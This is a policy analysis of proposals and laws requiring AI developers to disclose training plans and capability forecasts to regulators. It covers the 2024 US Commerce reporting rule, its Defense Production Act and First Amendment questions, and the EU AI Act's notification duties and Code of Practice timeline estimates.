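# Requiring AI developers to share their capability forecasts with regulators

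## What a capability forecast is and why officials would want one

A capability forecast is a developer's dated or conditional statement of what an AI model it has not yet finished will be able to do, such as "If we double the data, the next model should solve about half of this test." Since 2023, researchers and lawmakers have proposed several schemes under which developers would share these forecasts, and the plans behind them, with government officials before the model exists. Few rules explicitly require a capability forecast. Laws more often require developers to give notice of an upcoming large training run, or to provide information about the model after the run ends.

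The schemes respond to a gap between when a company knows about a new model and when officials do. Before a company starts a large training run, the long and expensive process in which a model learns from data on many thousands of chips, it knows how big the run will be, when it should begin and end, and where the chips are. Its researchers also have a rough idea of what the model will be able to do, because they have trained smaller models and watched them improve. Belfield (2025) argues in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that companies already hold this information and wouldn't have to produce it specially for a regulator. Officials tend to hear of the model much later, when someone tests it or when it goes on sale. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, called this a "foresight gap".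 They wrote in the week that the British government secured pledges of early access from three AI companies, and they doubted that early access alone would close the gap, because a government can only try out a model that already exists.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, is a recent example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its test results, reports that staff could use an early version inside the company from February 24, 2026. The card came out on April 7 and reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. About a week later, the model had found thousands of major flaws in software such as browsers and operating systems, and 99 per cent of them had no patch, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic briefed senior US officials before it gave a few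 corporate partners access, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Gizmodo, but the model already worked by then. A capability forecast could have recorded whether anyone at Anthropic expected the leap before training began, and how confidently.

US policy has since moved to a slightly earlier point in a model's life, though not as early as the training run. Concern over Mythos prompted Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It expressly creates no licensing requirement. According to TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with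 new executive order*, the 30-day limit was a compromise between the 90 days in the draft and the 14 that technology companies wanted. Developers could also ask officials whether a model still "under development" falls under the framework. This is the closest the framework comes to an exchange about future capabilities, but the answer depends on a classified test of cyber capabilities, so a testable version of the model must already exist.

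The White House finalized the framework in August without publishing it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers as an unknown. When officials have stepped in, they have done so at the end of the process. In June 2026, for example, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, customer by customer, over security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Several bills in Congress would make evaluations before release mandatory, but none had become law by late November (Tam, *United States*). California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents after they happen.

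### The terms

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A common legal threshold for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, is 10^26 FLOP. Lawmakers like compute as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

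A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's training error from its compute, size or amount of training data. Training error measures how badly the model predicts the text or other data it learns from. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their errors and extend the curve to the large model they plan to train. Officials care more about downstream capability, meaning what the model can do on real tasks or benchmarks. An accurate prediction of training error is not enough on its own to predict downstream capability accurately.

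A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a law or a company's own policy requires extra safeguards. For example, a threshold might be the point where a model lets a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one example of a dangerous capability. Companies have their own names for these levels, such as "AI Safety Levels" and "Critical Capability Levels".

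Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. Mythos was deployed internally for six weeks before its system card came out. The period can be much longer. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher in December 2021, but Anderljung and colleagues note that its documentation indicates it was developed in December 2020. They add that a company may never release some models broadly and may instead use them to develop other products. A rule that takes effect only at release would never cover such models.

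### Plans, extrapolations and judgements

Belfield's list of what a company could share before a training run includes the start and end dates, expected compute, the training data, the location and power source of the computing cluster, security measures, the expected capability level, and whether the model will approach a risk threshold. The list is a suggestion for fleshing out the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Some of the items, such as existing security measures, describe the present. The rest concern the future, in three ways that matter a great deal to anyone who wants to verify them.

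In a plan, a developer states what it intends to do. Suppose a company tells officials that it will train for 90 days on 100,000 chips at a named site and use 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site performs 4 × 10^19 a second and about 3.1 × 10^26 in 90 days, which matches the stated total. A stated total of 10^27 would be inconsistent with the other figures. Large sites can also be checked physically (Belfield mentions that satellite data can reveal gas turbines or a connection to a nearby power plant). An official can therefore test a plan for consistency before the run begins and compare it with events afterwards. But a departure from the plan doesn't prove that the company lied, because the developer controls the outcome and may, for example, decide in week three to halve the run.

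An extrapolation extends a trend measured on smaller models to a model that does not exist yet. It may predict a training error or a benchmark score, for instance that the model will solve 60 per cent of a fixed set of cybersecurity problems. Before training, an official can do little more than ask for the smaller models' scores and redo the fit. After training, the forecast is in principle easy to check by running the test and comparing the result with the predicted 60 per cent. This only works if the developer and the regulator have agreed in advance which problems count, what tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets, because each of these choices can change the score.

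Judgements are harder still to check. They give someone's considered opinion where there is no trend to extrapolate, such as the chance that the next model will cross a capability threshold, or the year in which AI systems will do most of a company's research. Suppose a developer puts the chance of crossing its biological-weapons threshold at 20 per cent, and the model crosses it. This does not show that the forecast was wrong, since events with a 20 per cent chance happen one time in five. Officials could check whether about ten out of fifty such forecasts come true, but a developer that trains two such models a year would need twenty-five years to produce that many. The developer often also decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold. A date for automated research means little until people agree on how much human direction "automated" research can involve.

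Belfield hopes that officials can check the different kinds of information against one another. Expected capability should be in some proportion to the length of the run, the compute and the size of the dataset. If the four are consistent, officials can have more confidence in each, and if not, they have a reason to ask questions. This seems like a good way to find mistakes, but it is weaker against a developer that wants to mislead, because a company that understates its compute can understate the other three to match. The link from compute to capability is also loose. Anderljung and colleagues point out that better data and new algorithmic ideas can also produce a leading model, so an honest report of a modest run with a high expected capability may look suspicious.

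### Arguments for and against disclosure

The case for disclosure is mostly that it would allow more time to prepare defences, and Mythos lends this some support. Thousands of software flaws take a while to patch, and a warning at the start of training would add the length of the training run to whatever notice officials get before release. The warning would have to be specific, though. A software company could act on a forecast that a model will be good at finding flaws in operating systems, but not on one that says only that it will be much more capable than the last.

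Evaluators need notice as well. Belfield argues that government testers can plan their work and keep capacity free if they know when a training run will end. The US tester is CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A body this small would gain a lot from knowing what is coming, but it may not have anyone free to read the filings.

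Rules take longer to prepare than tests. Mulani and Whittlestone describe policymaking after the launch of ChatGPT as hasty and panicked, and blame this on governments' inability to foresee new capabilities. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue more generally that governments should start collecting information now and put off restrictive decisions, because they do not yet know how they will need to regulate AI and institutions take years to build. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible, which is plausible if a company only has to share an existing plan, but less so if it has to work out a judgement and defend it.

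The most basic objection is that the forecasts may be inaccurate. Belfield concedes that training runs are not an exact science and that surprises happen. Anderljung and colleagues want regulators to have more visibility partly because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. This creates some tension in the case for disclosure, since if they do arise unexpectedly, forecasts of them will often be wrong. The objection is much weaker against sharing plans, because an official who knows only the date and size of a training run still knows when to look for a surprise.

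Trade secrets are the companies' most direct concern. A competitor can use dates and compute figures to work out when a product will appear, how well it may perform and what it cost. Belfield proposes publishing some items and giving others only to governments, and Mulani and Whittlestone would restrict the full reports to a few trusted officials. Both proposals would keep competitors from reading the secrets in a public register, but somebody could still steal the government's copy, which would hold several companies' secrets in one place.

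Sharing a forecast can also be a form of lobbying. A company that tells officials in confidence that a dangerous model is a year away is also making a case for some policy, perhaps one that would hurt its rivals more than itself. Public proposals already draw this suspicion. When Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, the White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting. Sacks was criticizing proposed rules rather than a forecast, but outsiders would find a private forecast harder to contest than a public proposal.

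### Four questions for any disclosure rule

The weight these arguments deserve depends on the rule's design. A duty to report the date of a training run is very different from a duty to estimate when AI will automate research, even if both are called transparency. Four questions help distinguish such rules.

1. What must the developer state? The answer may be a plan, an extrapolation or a judgement, and it matters whether the duty arises once, every quarter or whenever expectations change.
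2. Who can check the statement, and with what? An official may have electricity records, the scores of smaller models, access to staff, or only the developer's word.
3. What does a developer gain or lose by misstating? Penalties count here, but so do investors, competitors and the duties that a high forecast may bring. Mulani and Whittlestone also worry that a reporting scheme could discourage companies from running evaluations that might reveal risks, and they suggest assurances about how officials may use the information.
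4. What does the official do with the answer? A forecast might help an agency to schedule its testers, or it might trigger safeguards or delay a run. It might also go into a file that nobody opens, in which case the developer has taken on the risk of a leak for nothing.

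## The US rule proposed in 2024: quarterly reports of planned training runs

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring AI developers to report each quarter on any very large training runs they planned for the next six months. The rule never took effect, but its drafters had to decide who would report, how far ahead, and under what legal authority. The drafters of a law on capability forecasts would have to decide the same things.

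### From the executive order to the proposed rule

The proposal goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. The Secretary had 90 days to impose this requirement, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023).

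A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that could easily be modified to do so. This test is awkward to apply to a model that does not exist yet, because a company would need to forecast the model's capabilities to know whether it had to report. The compute threshold in Biden's order, 10^26 operations, avoids this problem. Commerce could revise the technical conditions, and Covington pointed out that it might do so to cover more models.

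On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent a survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. By September it had received responses from major AI developers and from companies that supply them with computing power, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The answers are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how complete or accurate they were. But the survey was mandatory, and the order it implemented covered planned training as well as training in progress, so US officials seem to have compelled companies to disclose training plans at least once.

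The rule, which the Bureau published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, would have turned this single survey into a regular duty.

### What a company would have filed

The duty to report would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to anyone located in the United States, and to any organization formed under US law, including its foreign branches. It would have covered universities as well as companies. A Chinese company training a model in China would not have had to report.

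A company would have had to file a notice for a training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also have had to file one for acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with machines linked at more than 300 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations a second. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, a cluster reaches that maximum at 100,000 chips. Running at 40 per cent of its maximum, it would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A company with a quarter as many chips would need about 116 days for the same run. It would not have to report its cluster, but it would have to report the run if it exceeded 10^26 operations.

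The definition of training also covered later stages, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the model's behaviour, but the Bureau did not tell companies to add the stages together. A company that used 7 × 10^25 operations in its main run and 5 × 10^25 in later training could have argued that no single run exceeded the threshold. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which Biden's order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations, were to be covered by a separate survey.

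Notices would have been due by email on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15. Each would have covered the quarter just ended and the six months ahead, so a notice sent on April 15 would have had to include everything planned up to October 15. Because the six-month windows overlap, a company that planned well ahead would have first reported a run between three and six months before it started. A company that decided on a run in late April and began it in June would have first reported it in July, after training had started.

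The company's first email would only have to identify the activities. The Bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them. If officials wanted clarification, it would have seven days to respond and could ask for more time. If a company sent its notice on April 15 about a run due to start on May 1, and the Bureau sent its questions the same day, the full answers could arrive as late as May 15, two weeks into training. Officials would have no power under the rule to delay the run while they waited.

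For each of the seven quarters after reporting an activity, a company had to report any new activity or affirm that it had none. It could stop only after seven affirmations in a row. This requirement is sensible because officials can't tell whether a company that says nothing has no plans or has ignored the rule, whereas they can later hold a false affirmation against it. But the requirement would not have helped with a company that had never reported anything, because such a company did not have to affirm anything.

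The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 technology companies, all well-resourced, exceeded the thresholds at the time. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies. That is about two months of one person's work, a small fraction of the effort needed to train a frontier model. The estimate covers describing plans and existing tests. A careful capability forecast, with its own experiments on smaller models, might take much longer.

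The Bureau asked for public comments by October 11, 2024, especially on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds and the storage of the answers. It described the information as extremely sensitive and had not yet decided how best to collect and store it. The quarterly notices alone would have given the Bureau several competitors' plans for the next six months.

### Plans and test results, but no forecasts

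Under the proposed text in the Federal Register, the Bureau's follow-up questions had to address ongoing or planned training and its physical and digital security. They also had to address who owns and holds the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), how the company protects them, and the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing in which people attack a system to find its flaws. The Bureau could also ask for other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

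The proposed rule would not have required companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training or testing it. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations would have described the run in advance and, once it had a model to test, reported how far the model helped testers with, say, biological weapons or software exploits.

The Bureau could perhaps have asked companies for capability forecasts anyway, because its questions could go beyond the listed subjects and the final category is broad. "What do you expect this model to be able to do?" is arguably a question about risks to national security. But the rule specified no benchmark, level of confidence or later comparison between the forecast and the results, so a vague answer would have satisfied it as well as a precise one.

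Leaving forecasts out made the rule easier to follow and enforce. But it also meant the Bureau would have received much the same notice whether developers expected a run to bring a modest improvement or a leap like that of Claude Mythos Preview.

### What happened after January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 with Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he issued Executive Order 14179. In its fifth section, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, he told his advisers to immediately review all regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order.

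The Bureau had not finalized its rule when the order was revoked. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalized in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), though the entry relies on a copy from November 2024. The revocation removed the presidential instruction on which the Bureau was acting, and Trump's own order of June 2026 expands voluntary oversight instead. The quarterly duty therefore never got beyond a proposal, although the January 2024 survey had already been completed under the revoked order.

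A later president could try to revive the rule, because the Bureau based it on the Defense Production Act of 1950 as well as Biden's order.

### The Defense Production Act as a legal basis

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in the first months of the Korean War. The Act is best known for letting the president finance the production of scarce goods and require suppliers to fill government orders first. Under 50 U.S.C. 4555, the president may also require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This expressly includes studies of how well American industry can support the national defence. An earlier president delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

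The Bureau has long used this power to survey industries. It typically asks companies about their employment, supply chains, finances, research and "competitive outlook", so a question about the future is not new. Answers are confidential by law unless the president finds that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is a separate crime. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations, but the risk of prison may concern its executives more.

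The Bureau argued that AI fell under the Act because military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software already depended on AI models and would depend on them more. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies were building advanced models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence use, and whether adversaries could misuse them. The government could then decide whether to stimulate the development of particular models or invest in countermeasures.

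Republican lawmakers and free-market groups objected that Biden had stretched the Act far beyond its purpose. Their case has some force. The Act's definition of national defence covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activities, but it doesn't mention AI. Studies of industrial capacity are also usually done once, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted reports every quarter with no end date. Some of the Bureau's questions look more like safety regulation than industrial planning, and its announcement of the rule stressed strict standards of safety and reliability and a limited risk of misuse. Critics could argue that if the government wants to supervise the safety of commercial AI, it should ask Congress for a law that does so.

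In the Bureau's favour, the information power is worded very broadly, and a duty to report is a much lighter intervention than a licence or a ban. Presidents of both parties have also used the Act for aims far removed from weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) mentions clean energy under Biden and natural gas infrastructure under Trump. These examples involve the Act's financing powers, though, so they are better evidence of how presidents use the Act than of how a court would read the information power. No court ruled on the use of the Act for AI reporting before Trump revoked the order. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, which would make the Bureau's position harder to defend now than when Biden signed the order.

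A request for capability forecasts might fit the Act better than some of what the Bureau did request. If the purpose is to learn whether American industry can supply the armed forces, the Bureau has an obvious reason to ask what next year's models will be able to do. A forecast of how a model might help terrorists is less closely related to that purpose, although the Bureau would reply that it must prepare the defence industry for that too.

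The rule also has a practical weakness, because most of the Act keeps expiring. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few permanent sections, and the information power is not among them. The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not extend it until November. A quarterly notice due on October 15 of that year would have fallen in the gap. The Act now expires on December 11, 2026, under a stopgap funding act printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Trump signed that act on September 2, the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reported. A House bill would extend the expiring powers to September 2031. It passed committee by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 but had no companion in the Senate by mid-August, the Congressional Research Service noted. A reporting duty meant to track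 several generations of models would need a longer-lasting legal authority.

### Is a forecast a fact or an opinion?

Even a clear statute would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The protection extends to companies, but its strength depends largely on what they are required to say.

The government has the most freedom when it requires purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own products or services. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, courts generally uphold such a requirement if it is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Other rules on commercial speech must pass a stricter test. If a law compels speech that is not commercial, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government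 must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

Most of the information the Bureau proposed to collect in 2024 looks factual. A statement such as "We intend to start a run of 3 × 10^26 operations in June" is about the future, but it reports an intention that the company either has now or doesn't. The scores of smaller models are also facts. An extrapolation from those scores is harder to classify, because a company can truthfully report that its fitted curve predicts a score of 60 per cent, but someone had to choose the curve. If officials demand the probability that a model will help a non-expert build a weapon, the company has to form an opinion on a contested subject and state it as its own.

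*X Corp. v. Bonta* shows why this difference could decide a case. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year to the state's attorney general on, among other things, whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, sued. On September 4, 2024, a week before Commerce published its rule, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment. The judges applied strict scrutiny because they found that the reports would reveal a company's views on divisive questions and were not commercial speech. They rejected the state's argument that it was only asking for transparency. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

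A forecast of benchmark scores is very different from a definition of hate speech, and a court might well treat it as technical information about a product. But the case also suggests a problem that could affect even uncontroversial forecasts. A confidential forecast sent to a regulator does not advertise or sell anything. If a court concluded that it was therefore not commercial speech, the government could lose the benefit of the lenient *Zauderer* test.

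The litigation over SB 261, a California law on climate risk, involves something closer to forecasting. The law requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million that do business in the state to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change and what they are doing about them. Such a report has to include a view of what may happen to the business, as well as any measurements. The US Chamber of Commerce and other groups sued. In August 2025 a federal district judge treated the reports as commercial speech and refused to block the law. On November 18, 2025, about six weeks before the first reports were due, the Ninth Circuit barred the state from enforcing SB 261 during the appeal. The Ninth Circuit heard argument in January 2026.

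In the same order, the court declined to suspend SB 253, a companion law that requires companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The order is weak evidence that the judges would generally let a state require measurements but not predictions, because they gave no reasons and may have suspended SB 261 because its deadline was much closer.

### Reports that only officials see

Both California laws led to public reports, whereas the Commerce rule would have kept answers confidential. Some courts have been more willing to uphold reporting requirements when the answers are confidential. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit rejected a lawyer's claim that a tax form on large cash payments compelled him to speak. The court distinguished supplying information to the government from having to spread a message. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC*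 (2011), an investment manager objected to filing quarterly reports of its holdings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the duty to report to the Commission, stressing that the Commission was the only audience at that stage.

These decisions would help to defend a confidential report of planned training runs. They would help less with forecasts, because the lawyer and the investment manager had to supply facts about payments and holdings. A reporting requirement can also be struck down even if the reports are confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that charities give California the names of their major donors, although the state was supposed to keep the names private. That case concerned freedom of association, but the Ninth Circuit has since relied on it in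 a dispute about compelled speech.

*NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided in August 2024, is probably the most awkward precedent for a forecasting mandate. California had required online businesses to assess whether a new service or feature might harm children before launching it, and to give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The assessments would stay confidential. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about potential harm. It rejected the argument that the First Amendment didn't apply because the reports were confidential. A requirement to forecast an AI model's national security risks before training it would closely resemble California's.

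The court was also troubled that California was using the assessments to make companies act, in effect, as its censors by restricting what children could read and watch. A forecast of whether a model can find software flaws doesn't put the same pressure on lawful expression. The federal government could also argue that it has a compelling interest in national security, though it would still have to show that it could not protect that interest with a less intrusive request.

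The legally safest design would probably ask for existing records. An order to hand over the scaling-law fits and internal estimates that a company has already made resembles an ordinary demand for business documents, which courts routinely accept. An order to write a new estimate of danger would be open to the argument that succeeded in *NetChoice*. But a company could respond to a demand for existing records by writing less down, which would leave officials with little information.

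## The European Union: notice before training and estimates of when the next risk level will be reached

The European Union already requires something close to what the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, a company must notify officials once it knows that a very large model will pass a compute threshold, which will often be before training starts. This notice describes the company's plan. Some companies have also agreed to make a capability forecast by signing a voluntary code of practice, under which they estimate when they will have a model that is more dangerous, by their own measures, than any they have now.

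### Notice of a large model

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to a "provider", a company or other body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, wherever it is based. Extra duties apply if the model has "systemic risk", which depends on whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the US proposal.

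The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, without delay and within two weeks at most. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two weeks run from the day the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". Notice can therefore be due before the model meets the condition. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, the law firm's copy of one of the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and explain its rules, says that training takes considerable planning and companies allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

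Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate a model's total training compute before starting the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities. If the estimate reaches 10^25 FLOP, the provider should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, the provider should keep tracking its actual and expected compute in case the total later reaches that threshold.

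This could give officials earlier notice than the US proposal. A company that decided on a large run in late April and began it in June would have to notify the Commission by mid-May, whereas under the Commerce rule it would have first reported the run in July. But outsiders can't easily tell when a company "knew". A company that left the size of its run undecided until the day before training could give notice almost two weeks into the run.

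The notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it, for example from the number and speed of its chips or the size of the model and its training data. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent, in the provider's best judgement, so a stated 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP would be acceptable if the true figure were between about 1.6 and 3.0 × 10^25. The provider does not have to include the start date, the location of the chips or what it expects the model to be able to do, all of which are on Belfield's list of information worth sharing.

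The Commission counts compute more strictly than the US proposal does, because a provider must add the compute from later training to that of its main run. The provider must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data it discards. It may leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation). A distilled model may therefore be more capable than its own compute suggests. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, but only if it knows the model exists.

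It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company never intends to sell. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company might argue that a model still in training is exempt. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and recital 112 supports this view, at least for models intended for the market. The company's argument would be stronger for a model meant only for internal deployment, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

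The 10^25 FLOP threshold is becoming less informative. The chairs of the group that drafted the safety chapter of the code of practice expected only about five to 15 companies to have systemic-risk duties. Their statement, published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models may exceed the threshold within a few years. Officials would then learn very little from a notice that a model will cross it. The compute figure would still be useful, because a company that reported 5 × 10^25 FLOP in its last notice and reports 10^27 in its next is clearly attempting something new.

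### Forecasts from companies that want an exemption

A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider has to prove this, and for this purpose the European Commission does ask for a capability forecast. The provider should include the benchmark results it has or, if the model is unfinished, the results it forecasts, "for example based on scaling analyses". The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's size, training data, expected use of tools and other features that affect capability.

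Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. It has tested smaller models and expects the new one to solve 40 per cent of a set of problems, compared with 80 per cent for the leading models. If the Commission accepts the argument that the model will be much less capable than the leading ones, the company no longer has the extra duties. If the finished model then solves 75 per cent, the company must notify the Commission again, because the facts behind the decision have changed substantially. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

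This is a better way to check a forecast than the US proposal offered, since the company has to commit to a result and faces a consequence if it is wrong. But the company has an obvious reason to forecast low. Its duties continue while the Commission considers its argument, but if the Commission accepts the argument, the company has lighter duties until any later reversal.

The larger limitation is that this procedure is of little use to companies at the frontier. A developer that hopes to build the world's best model can hardly argue that the model will fall well short of the most advanced ones. It can't rely on planned safeguards either, because the Commission does not accept them as grounds for an exemption. The Commission is therefore likely to receive benchmark forecasts mainly for less advanced models.

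### The Code's timeline estimates

For the leading developers, the relevant text is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what a signatory's safety framework must contain. Among other things, the signatory must define "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels of capability and work much like the capability thresholds in companies' own policies. It must do this for at least four risks:

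- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

For each risk, at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.

The forecasting requirement is in Measure 1.1, point (2)(c). For every risk with tiers, the signatory must estimate in its framework when it reasonably foresees having a model above the "highest systemic risk tier already reached" by any of its current models. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates produced with other companies. The signatory must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

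The estimate concerns when a company will "have" the model, not when it will release it, so it should take account of any model that the company has so far used only internally. It also covers the company's models as a whole. If a company estimates that it will pass its next cyber tier in 2028, officials can't tell from that estimate which training run will produce the model, but they could compare it with the company's Article 52 notices and ask about a likely candidate.

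A signatory must send its unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, within five business days of approving it internally. The same deadline applies to each update. Samwald and colleagues also tie the framework's deadline to the Article 52 notice. A signatory must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. A new signatory might therefore take two weeks to file its notice, four to approve the framework and one to send it. The AI Office would then have the estimates about seven weeks after the company knew that its model would cross the threshold, perhaps in the middle of a three-month training run.

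After that, the signatory must keep the framework up to date and reassess it at least once a year, or sooner if its models are likely to develop materially different capabilities. Each update must be dated and explain what changed. An official could therefore see, for example, that a company had moved its estimate for biological weapons from 2029 to 2027 and why, which would be useful even if both dates turned out to be wrong.

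The Model Report that a signatory sends the AI Office about each model contains a second, shorter-range forecast. According to the chapter as printed by the Future of Life Institute, the report must describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions and more advanced models may differ in their capabilities and tendencies. This description need only be "high-level", so "better at long programming tasks" might be enough. The company must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The AI Office normally receives the first report by the time the model goes on sale, which would be too late for a forecast about that same model to be useful.

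### What is law and what follows from signing

Article 52 requires every provider whose model meets the condition to notify the Commission. If a provider fails to do so, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company. Only providers that sign the Code commit to giving timeline estimates. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The news site PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign.

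Meta still has to obey the Act. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. None of these legal duties expressly includes a timeline estimate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects companies that sign the Code to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove their compliance in another way. A company that does not want to tell the Commission when it expects to build a more dangerous model can therefore stay out of the Code and accept the extra paperwork.

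The position is less clear for a company that has signed the Code. As part of monitoring the Act, the Commission checks whether signatories follow the Code. But Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and failing to follow it is probably not conclusive evidence of a breach. If a signatory left out its estimate for cyberattacks, the Commission could reasonably object that the company was no longer following the Code. To fine the company, it would probably have to show that the omission also breached the Act, for instance because the company had failed to assess a systemic risk properly.

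The Code also gives signatories some protection if their expectations change. Under one of its recitals, information about future developments and business activities is "subject to change". This is sensible because companies would otherwise have a reason to make their estimates as vague as possible. But it also makes it harder to hold a company accountable for giving an estimate it never believed.

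### Whether anyone could show an estimate to be wrong

The public may never see the estimates that the AI Office receives. Under the Code, signatories publish a summary of their frameworks only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A company could easily argue that the date of its next big improvement is commercially sensitive.

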